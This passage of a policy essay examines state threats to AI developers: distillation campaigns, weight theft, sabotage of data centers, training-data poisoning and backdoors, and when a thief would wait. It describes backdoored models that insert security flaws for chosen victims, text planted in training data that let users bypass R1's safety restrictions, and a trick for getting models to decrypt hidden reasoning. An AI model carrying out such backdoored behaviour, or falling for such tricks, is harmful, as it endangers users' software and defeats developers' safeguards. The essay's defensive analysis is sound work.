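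Anthropic had published smaller figures earlier in the year, first in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and then in an accusation against Alibaba that Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes:

| Companies accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
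| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their figures could count some exchanges twice. At its peak, the later campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day. If 3,500 accounts shared them equally, each made about 860 a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

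Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations through Claude and used its answers as training data. Some of those conversations contained sensitive information.

OpenAI has described a more technical method. Some models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the developer hides this reasoning from users because it is especially useful for training another model. Beginning in July 2026, operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out. They did not break into a database. OpenAI linked a core group of them to people associated with Moonshot, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*.

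American agencies issued their own warning in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but they do not claim that it ran them.

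Some of the advisory's details look unreliable. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they do not say so. China rejects the broader accusation. Its embassy called a similar White House claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

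Distillation reduces the need to steal weights because it gives a company much of a model's practical value at little risk. Mahmood, a witness before a House committee on China, said that Chinese companies use it to build models close to the best ones without costly innovation. Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction* reports the agencies' warning that distillation reduces the computing power, electricity and basic research a developer needs. A company that loses its accounts can open new ones and distill again when a better model comes out.

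Copying a model through its answers is much easier to notice than a quiet intrusion, because it takes so many questions. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the agencies advise AI companies to look for accounts that run around the clock. They also suggest varying the answers, or sending suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them.

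A student model learns only from the answers its makers can collect from a teacher model, so outsiders cannot copy a developer's newest model this way if it is kept for internal use. Collecting answers also does not give them the training code or methods, and it reveals little of what the safeguards block. The student may do worse than its teacher on kinds of questions its makers did not ask. Someone who steals the weights has the complete model, including abilities that the safeguards held back.

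A state that only wants to use a model may not need to steal it. Anthropic reports that hackers whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, used Claude at nearly every stage of operations against Ukrainian and other targets. But a developer can close an account, while it has no control over stolen weights running on someone else's computers. A state therefore still has reason to steal weights if it needs a model that its rival cannot switch off or has not released.

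### Cutting off power and cooling

Sabotaging an AI developer would fit Volt Typhoon's suspected purpose more closely than theft would, and the attacker might not have to enter the developer's network. Data centers depend on the electric grid, and Volt Typhoon has already broken into American electric utilities. Someone who could open breakers at a substation could cut off the data centers it supplies. But no published list of victims shows which utilities serve AI data centers. The attacker would also still need a path to the controls, knowledge of the equipment and a tested way to cause a lasting outage.

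Backup power makes a short outage less useful to the attacker. Batteries can keep computers running for the first few minutes, and generators can then take over for as long as fuel keeps arriving. An owner may choose not to provide backup power for all the chips used for training, because training can resume from a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model that developers save regularly. If a developer saves a checkpoint every three hours, a two-day outage delays training by two days, plus the time needed to restart and to redo up to three hours of lost work.

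Cooling is another possible target. Thousands of chips in one building produce a lot of heat, and the pumps and chillers that remove it run on operational technology (OT) much like a water utility's. The 2024 advisory on Volt Typhoon already mentioned server-room air-conditioning as a possible target. Chips normally slow down or switch off before they overheat, so the most likely result is an interruption. To destroy equipment, an attacker would also have to defeat that protection.

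The Gladstone report makes the strongest claim about how long an outage could last. According to Perrigo, it describes an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. The published version leaves out the method, so outsiders cannot check the cost or the damage. The $20,000 may also exclude the work of finding the weakness and gaining access.

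China makes most or all of the world's supply of many important data center parts. Some have waiting lists of several years, so an attacker who destroyed one could stop the data center until a replacement arrived. The Harris brothers expect China would also delay shipments if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A buyer would struggle to tell a deliberate delay from an ordinary backlog.

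The estimate of six months to a year depends on which part the attacker destroys and whether the owner can get a replacement from a warehouse or a second data center. An owner with a spare transformer on site might be running again in weeks. The Harris brothers heard of one attempted attack on an unnamed component of an AI data center. If it had succeeded, it would have stopped the whole facility for months. In Perrigo's account, they name neither the target nor the attacker, so readers can't tell whether a state was responsible.

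Spreading work over several sites further protects a developer. Suppose a developer divides its computing equally among five data centers and an attacker has an independent 30 percent chance of disabling each one. The attacker has an 83 percent chance of disabling at least one, but only about a 0.2 percent chance of disabling all five. If one center stays offline for six months, the developer loses a fifth of its computing for 26 weeks, equivalent to about five weeks of full capacity.

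These figures are invented, and two things could make the real loss larger. The sites may use the same cooling controllers or management software, so one flaw could give an attacker access to all of them. The developer may also run its most important training job at a single site, because the chips must constantly exchange data and distance slows that exchange. An attacker who knew which site that was could cause much more delay than one who chose at random, so access to the developer's office network would help even an attacker who planned to attack through the utility.

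### Tampering with training

An intruder inside the developer's own network could damage the model instead of cutting the power. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from model subversion, which makes it serve someone else's interests.

An attacker might sabotage a model by corrupting its training data so that the model learns less or wastes computing power. Banerjee and Aarne consider this relatively easy to detect, because developers test their models for performance. The developer could then return to a checkpoint from before the tampering, losing about a month of training if it took a month to notice the problem. But it might blame a programming mistake and never look for an intruder, who could then do the same thing to the next model.

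Subversion can involve a backdoor, hidden behavior triggered by a particular word or situation. A model with a backdoor might write safe code for most users but insert security flaws when the software appears to belong to an American government contractor. A backdoor is the nearest equivalent in a model to Volt Typhoon's access to infrastructure, because it does no harm until the attacker's conditions are met.

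Banerjee and Aarne imagine how this could happen in 2028. Chinese operatives trick employees of an AI company into revealing their passwords and keep access to its systems. The operatives study how the company filters its training data, then fill public code collections with harmful examples designed to pass the filters. The company itself then trains a model on those examples. Nine months after the model's release, researchers discover that it has been adding flaws to American software.

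Parts of this scenario have a basis in real events. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code collections that DeepSeek used for training. Users could then bypass the safety restrictions of its R1 model. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found that 250 harmful documents were enough to put a backdoor in models of various sizes. But that backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters (individual weights), far fewer than leading models probably have. It would be much harder to build a backdoor that inserts subtle flaws for selected victims and survives the developer's tests.

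Backdoors, like stolen passwords, can also stop working over time. AI companies replace their models often, so the attacker has to get the harmful examples into each new model's training data. Text left on public websites might end up there without another break-in, unless the company improves its filters.

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that states are unlikely to put substantial resources into AI sabotage at current levels of capability. They point out that states have usually sabotaged military technology or critical infrastructure, as with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. They expect this to change if AI becomes central to developing and operating weapons.

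### Deterrence by sabotaging AI projects

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could stop any country from using AI to dominate the others. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

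If one state seemed close to building an AI system that would give it lasting power over its rivals, those rivals would have reason to sabotage the project. They could begin by spying on it and covertly spoiling its training runs. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. A state that expected this response would have little reason to start such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

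The proposal is attractive because it does not require rivals to trust each other, and it accounts for how a government might behave if it believed it was about to lose permanently. But there is no public case of one state sabotaging another's AI project, so the claim that this deterrence already exists is based on what states could do and would want to do.

The proposal would also give states a reason to pre-position in their rivals' AI developers and power suppliers, and to renew that access as the rivals built new sites. A state would also need spies in its rivals' projects to learn when one was close to success. Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma would apply too, because a victim could not easily tell whether an intruder wanted to steal the model, watch its progress or destroy it.

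Backup power, checkpoints and spare parts weaken the threat of sabotage. If they limit the delay to a few weeks, the state behind the project may accept it. The saboteur could attack again, but each attack would help the victim find the saboteur's remaining access. States could still bomb the data centers, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognize, and that damage would be harder to repair. Deterrence would then depend on whether a government would bomb another nuclear power's territory over an AI project that might fail.

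Even an attack through computer networks could escalate. Cutting off a data center through the local utility might also cut off homes and hospitals. During a dispute over Taiwan, American leaders might take such an attack for the start of a wider attack on infrastructure and respond with force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building data centers away from cities and making clear in advance which actions would lead to which responses. Those steps could reduce civilian harm and confusion, but the American and Chinese governments would still have to agree on what counts as a dangerous project, and each would have reason to hide how far its own project had advanced.

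## Whether a state would wait to steal the most valuable AI model

A state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project has good reason to delay its attack until the project is close to success. A state that wants to steal a model might also wait. If it expects to steal from an AI developer only once, it will want the best model it can get, and a better one than today's may be only months away.

The argument that a state would time a theft in this way has four premises:

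1. The state can enter an AI developer's network well before the developer trains the model that the state most wants.
2. It can stay there without anyone noticing.
3. It can recognize a decisive model, meaning one whose possession would alter the balance of power between states.
4. It can copy the model's weights before the developer stops it.

If all four hold, a developer that has gone years without a theft may wrongly conclude that its security can prevent one. Its security may only have made theft slow or risky, so that the intruder left the early, least valuable models alone and kept the access to steal a later one.

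### The debate in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains a detailed version of the argument. In its account of mid-2026, Chinese intelligence agencies plan to steal the weights of Agent-1, a model from the invented American company OpenBrain. They think they can do it with help from their spies, but "perhaps only once", because OpenBrain would detect the theft and tighten its security. China's leaders have to decide whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model. If they wait, OpenBrain may improve its security enough to keep them out.

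AI 2027 describes a scenario in which China waits until February 2027, when its leaders recognize the importance of Agent-2 and order its theft, which succeeds. Russia tries to steal the same model but fails because it waited too long and had not infiltrated the right places.

AI Futures Project assumes in its scenario that Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years, keeping up with its research and sometimes taking code. Code is easier to steal than weights, and the company is less likely to notice. China delays only the theft of the weights, because that would expose its access.

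*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post that Banerjee calls hastily written, also raises the possibility that attackers would have only "one chance", since the developer would respond with tighter security. But it adds that attackers may well have many chances, because security is hard. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues more narrowly that the real risk to the United States is the theft of unreleased models.

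These works show how people who follow AI closely think a state might reason. They are not evidence that Chinese officials have had such a debate, and no public source reports one.

### How far Volt Typhoon supports the argument

Volt Typhoon's intrusions are good evidence that a state can enter a network early and stay there unseen, at least in American infrastructure, where the group kept some footholds for five years or more. An AI developer probably has more security staff than a small water utility, so an intruder would likely be detected sooner. But the group's victims also included defense contractors and IT firms.

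The Volt Typhoon case is much weaker evidence that a state would wait to steal an AI model. Volt Typhoon's suspected purpose is disruption, which is useful only in a crisis and reveals the intruder. Stolen weights are useful as soon as the thief can run them, and the victim may never learn of the theft. Spies such as QTFY usually take what they find immediately.

An AI model also loses value faster than access to a water plant does. The plant will need its pumps in five years as much as it does today, so an attacker loses little by waiting if the access lasts. If a thief waits five years to steal an AI model, much cheaper models will be able to do the same work.

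### When waiting pays

A simple calculation shows when a thief should wait. Let v1 be the value of today's model to the thief and v2 the value of a later one. Let s be the chance that the thief's access survives until the later model exists, if the thief does nothing to endanger it. Let q be the chance that the thief loses that access by stealing now.

A thief who waits can expect s × v2. A thief who steals now gets v1 immediately and may also get the later model, if the access survives both the theft and the ordinary risks. That is worth v1 + (1 − q) × s × v2. Waiting is better if

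s × v2 > v1 + (1 − q) × s × v2

Subtracting (1 − q) × s × v2 from both sides leaves

q × s × v2 > v1

The left side is the expected price of stealing early. It is the chance that the access would have lasted but the theft destroys it, multiplied by the value of the model that the thief then misses. If s is 0.6, the later model has to be worth this much more than today's:

| Chance that a theft now costs the access (q) | How many times more valuable the later model must be |
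|---|---|
| 0.1 | About 17 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.7 |

These numbers are illustrative. Outsiders cannot estimate q or s for a real developer, and an intelligence service would struggle to.

The condition explains why the same state might wait with one target and act immediately on another. A peacetime blackout in an American town is worth nothing to China, so waiting is better at almost any level of risk. A spy reading a ministry's email should take the messages now, because next year's will be worth about as much as this year's and q × s cannot be greater than 1. AI weights fall between these cases, because later models are usually better but today's model already has value.

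In *AI 2027*, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's research 50 percent faster, and Agent-2 triples its speed. If a model's value is the extra speed it provides, Agent-2 is worth four times as much as Agent-1. If s is 0.6, that difference justifies waiting when q is 0.5 but not when q is 0.1. At a q of 0.5, the case for waiting is stronger if the thief has only one chance.

By the same measure, China may have stolen too early in the scenario. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, describes a model that makes OpenBrain's research 1,000 times faster by December 2027, ten months after the theft. But Dean also expects OpenBrain to tighten its security in those months, partly because of the theft. In February, China could not have known how good the December model would be, or whether it could still get in by then.

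Axelrod and Iliev (2014) worked out a more general version of this problem in *Timing of cyber conflict*, covering any secret means of attacking a computer system. Its Persistence is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker leaves it unused, which corresponds to s. Its Stealth is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, which corresponds to s × (1 − q).

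In one of their examples, a die roll sets the stakes each year, gains lose a tenth of their value for each year they are delayed, and using the resource halves its chance of surviving. If the resource has a 10 percent chance of surviving unused, the attacker should use it whatever the roll. If it is certain to survive unused, the attacker should wait for a four or higher. Waiting is more worthwhile when a resource has high Persistence and low Stealth, and when rare events matter far more than ordinary ones.

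AI models have kept improving, while the rolls of a die don't tend to rise over time, so a thief has more reason to wait than this example suggests. But governments may not follow the calculation. Axelrod and Iliev describe how China cut off exports of rare-earth minerals in 2010, while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. China controlled 97 percent of world exports and could probably have kept that power for years. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers. Axelrod and Iliev think China would have done better to save its power for a more important dispute. Officials who want a success this year could make the same mistake by stealing an AI model too early.

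### What the calculation leaves out

The condition assumes that the later theft is as likely to succeed as one today. If better security at the developer halves the chance of copying the model, the later model has to be worth twice as much to justify waiting. With s at 0.6 and q at 0.5, the required ratio rises from 3.3 to 6.7.

A thief may also break in again. If the thief could recover lost access half the time after a theft, q would in effect fall from 0.5 to 0.25, which also doubles the required ratio. Banerjee's doubt about whether the thief gets only one chance therefore matters a great deal. A state with several ways into a company, or an insider nobody suspects, has less reason to wait.

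However, a thief who already has today's model may gain less from the next one, which would make a second theft less attractive. The calculation also assumes that q and s are known and leaves out the political consequences if the victim identifies the thief.

The rule has a further problem when there are many later models. Suppose a thief has only one chance, each new model is worth twice the last, and access has a 60 percent chance of surviving until the next model. Each wait raises the expected gain by 20 percent, so a thief who followed the rule would never steal anything while the pattern lasted. After waiting through five new models, the expected gain would be about 2.5 times the value of the original model. But the chance of still having access would be 0.6^5, or about 8 percent, and most governments would not accept a 92 percent chance of getting nothing. The thief needs some reason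 to stop waiting, such as a coming security upgrade, a war, or a model that seems good enough.

### Recognizing a decisive model

That last reason requires the thief to know what a model can do. In another scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, spies inside the American companies report on Agent-2's abilities, and Chinese leaders then order the theft. A spy could plausibly read a company's internal test results, but those results may be wrong or incomplete, and no test shows whether the next model will be much better.

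Without a good spy, a state may have to steal a model to learn what it can do. Lohn (2026), who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, made this point to a US congressional commission in April in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*. His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills that was not then available to outside testers. A state that steals a model to evaluate it is acting before it knows whether the model is decisive.

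Lohn also warned against assuming that China wants the same thing from AI as American companies do. He thinks those companies are racing to build the most capable systems whatever the cost, while China tries to spread cheap models that are good enough for many uses. Chinese officials also worry that a developer could build hidden triggers into a model, and they might have the same fear about a stolen one. If Lohn is right, the idea of a single decisive model may reflect American thinking more than Chinese. But he added that China's reasons to steal American AI are growing, especially because of AI's use in hacking.

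AI companies also hold secrets that are worth stealing quickly. According to Lohn, they have a backlog of thousands of software flaws that their models have found, which makes the companies more attractive targets. These flaws would be useful to a group like Volt Typhoon, but mainly before the software's makers and their customers fix them.

### How an AI developer differs from a utility

An AI developer changes its systems faster than a utility does. It adds computers, rewrites software and moves work between data centers, so an old password or a hidden program may stop working within months. That lowers s and makes waiting riskier. But rapid change also makes an intruder harder to find, because the company has trouble establishing what normal activity looks like. New employees and hurriedly installed servers can also give the intruder new ways in.

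The weights of leading models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent, according to a study of weight security by the research organization RAND (2024). By contrast, an intruder could take a utility's passwords in a fraction of a second. For example, if a model takes up two terabytes and the thief can send out 20 gigabytes a day without exceeding the developer's limits, the theft would take 100 days. If the developer has a 2 percent chance of noticing it each day, the thief's chance of finishing unseen is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent.

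*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies another advantage for the defender. The servers that run a language model do predictable work and mostly send out text, so unusual traffic should stand out. The attacker's main advantage is the enormous number of legitimate customer requests every day. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the weights makes limits on outgoing data less effective.

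Research methods are much harder to guard than weights. RAND notes in a separate report that a company can keep weights on secured servers, but its insights about training are spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. For the scenario, Dean compares stealing two terabytes of weights in a month with stealing one kilobyte of important secrets. He describes the second theft as about a million times smaller, though by his figures it is two billion times smaller. A theft that small is unlikely to make the thief lose access, so a state has good reason to take the secrets now, even while it waits to take the weights.

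Insiders can help with either theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* explicitly excludes attackers who copy the weights through a developer's laptop or carry away the device that holds them. Dean estimated that, at the end of 2024, about 1,000 employees at a leading American company could work with its weights. He assumes that about 0.5 percent of employees with access to secrets are compromised, roughly the rate of spies among the most important people in the Manhattan Project.

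If one in 200 employees were compromised, a group of 1,000 would include about five. The chance of at least one would still be 63 percent in a group of 200 and 39 percent in a group of 100, if the risks are independent. The rate is a guess, but it illustrates how limiting access reduces the danger without removing it. An insider also makes it easier for a state to wait, because an employee can keep access through every change of equipment, although the employee may resign or change sides.

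Utilities and AI developers are both vulnerable through their suppliers. Volt Typhoon attacked control planes, and an AI developer depends on such systems at its cloud provider, its data center operator and the companies that maintain its network. An intruder at a supplier could get back into the developer's computers after the developer had cleaned them. If several developers use the same supplier, the state could also watch all of them and choose the best model. But a single discovery could then end its access to all of them, as in the earlier calculation about shared risks.

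### Short leads and scarce chips

The value of a stolen model depends on how far ahead it is of what the thief already has. Lohn says that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders, while The Cipher Brief reports expert estimates of seven to ten months. If the lead were six months, a thief who needed 100 days to copy a model would lose more than half of the advantage before the copy was complete.

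Delay can protect even an important model if stealing it takes longer than the developer's lead lasts. But Volt Typhoon gained access to infrastructure and held it for a future crisis. If an intruder similarly prepared everything for a model theft in advance, and the copying itself took only hours, delay would fail. Developers therefore need to slow the copying as well as the break-in.

RAND found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models fell by half about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, in two years matching today's best model would take an eighth of the computing power, so today's model is worth most to a thief who takes it soon. Distillation and free Chinese models reduce its value further. This makes waiting to steal a later model more attractive, at least if the developer keeps that model to itself.

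A model that speeds up AI research could be different, because the thief could use it to build better models and turn a short lead into a lasting one. Banerjee thinks such models, while unreleased, would be the most valuable to steal. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped distillation and the evasion of chip export controls. Anthropic would benefit from both measures. A longer lead would make its models more valuable to steal and so increase the need for security.

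A thief also needs enough chips to run the model. In 2024, RAND considered this a small obstacle because running a model like GPT-4 cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which models need far more computing for each answer. A thief would then save the cost of training but still have to pay to run the model, which would be most of the total cost at the scale of today's leading products.

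China's shortage of advanced chips would reduce the value of a stolen model, especially for research that needs thousands of copies running at once, though the shortage would matter less for a few hacking operations. If later models need more computing power than earlier ones, the shortage also reduces the gain from waiting to steal a later one. A state might delay the theft until it had enough chips, but the model would lose value in the meantime.

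### RAND's security levels and developers' promises

RAND interviewed 32 people for its 2024 study, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies, and proposed five levels of security for model weights. Each level matches a class of attacker, which Dean summarizes as follows:

| Level | Attackers | Budget and time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
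| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million and several months |
| 4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in ordinary operations | Up to $10 million and a year |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion and several years |

The levels are now widely used to describe security, but they don't account well for an intruder who waits. A state can start with a cheap break-in while a company is at level 2 and still be inside when the company has bought the equipment for level 4. For his forecast, Dean defined each level as a 95 percent chance of preventing a theft that takes less than two months. A company could meet that standard against new attackers but still fail to stop one who had already spent three years learning its network.

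In early 2025, Dean placed companies like OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 and thought Google might be at level 3. He expected the leading American company to reach level 3 in 2026, and thought level 5 would take about another year even if the government made it a top priority. These are one forecaster's estimates, based partly on anonymous polls at security workshops. Outsiders cannot check them because the companies do not publish enough information.

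In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had publicly committed to protecting weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, which corresponds to level 3. Others had made no public security commitments. The level 3 commitments are useful, but they do not cover a state that is prepared to wait for years.

### Defenses against an intruder who waits

A developer that improves only its ability to notice a completed theft may not discourage a patient thief. Suppose today's model is worth 1 to the thief and the later one 5. The expected gains are then:

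| Developer's security | Steal now and try again | Wait | Better for the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position (s = 0.6, q = 0.5) | 2.5 | 3.0 | Wait |
| More likely to notice a completed theft (s = 0.6, q = 0.9) | 1.3 | 3.0 | Wait |
| More likely to remove a waiting intruder (s = 0.2, q = 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.0 | Steal now |

Detecting completed thefts makes stealing early less attractive but doesn't change the gain from waiting. Finding and removing intruders reduces the thief's best outcome from 3.0 to 1.5, although it may also lead the thief to steal sooner. The developer should usually accept that risk if its later models are much more valuable. An alarm that stops the copying before it is complete would be even better, because it reduces the gain from both stealing early and waiting.

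The best time for a thorough search is before a major training run. Once training starts, an intruder can steal a checkpoint well before the model is complete. The company will also be reluctant to disconnect its systems while thousands of expensive chips are working on the same job. The search should cover several years of records, since an intruder who is waiting may have done nothing in the past month.

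No search finds everything, so developers should also rebuild their most sensitive systems, using software whose origin they have verified and equipment they have checked. Restoring a server from last month's backup could also restore the intruder's access. The rebuild has to include the systems that manage the chips and assemble the company's software, because an intruder there could reinfect the rest.

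The company should change its credentials at the same time. In an AI developer's network, these include employees' passwords and the keys programs use to identify themselves to each other. Volt Typhoon's repeated thefts from the same victims show that changing credentials once is not enough. An intruder who can still reach the server that stores them will soon steal the new ones too.

The servers that hold the weights need few connections to the internet, and the company can block the rest. Limits on outgoing data can then make copying slow enough to detect. RAND points out that most people who use the weights in their work do not need to read the whole file. They can use a restricted system that runs the model without letting them copy it. The company could also require two people to approve any transfer of the weights, so that one spy or one stolen password would not be enough to steal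 them.

Dean thought that American companies would give employees broad access to the weights through 2025 because it helped them work faster. A company that fears falling behind its competitors may therefore put off restricting access until a model seems dangerous, and by then an intruder may have been inside its systems for years.

Suppliers need the same attention as the developer's own network. A developer can give each supplier access only to the systems it maintains, and only while it is working on them, and keep its own record of what the supplier does. It can also keep management consoles off the public internet. Attackers exploited Cisco's controllers for a long time, so a developer should not assume that a fully updated console is safe.

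A single company may not see enough to recognize a state's campaign. *AI Security Priorities* draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts in AI, government and security. They ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. The agenda also recommends that government share classified intelligence with AI companies. Some of its authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, but independent reviewers examined the agenda with that conflict in mind.

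Lohn proposes making some protections mandatory. American authorities already impose cybersecurity rules on pipelines and railways, and he thinks CISA may be able to require AI companies to adopt security measures, or at least to report breaches. In his view, state laws in California and New York require cyber defenses only in general terms. A duty to report would help most against an intruder who waits, because other companies could learn what to look for from one company's discovery before the intruder had stolen anything from them.
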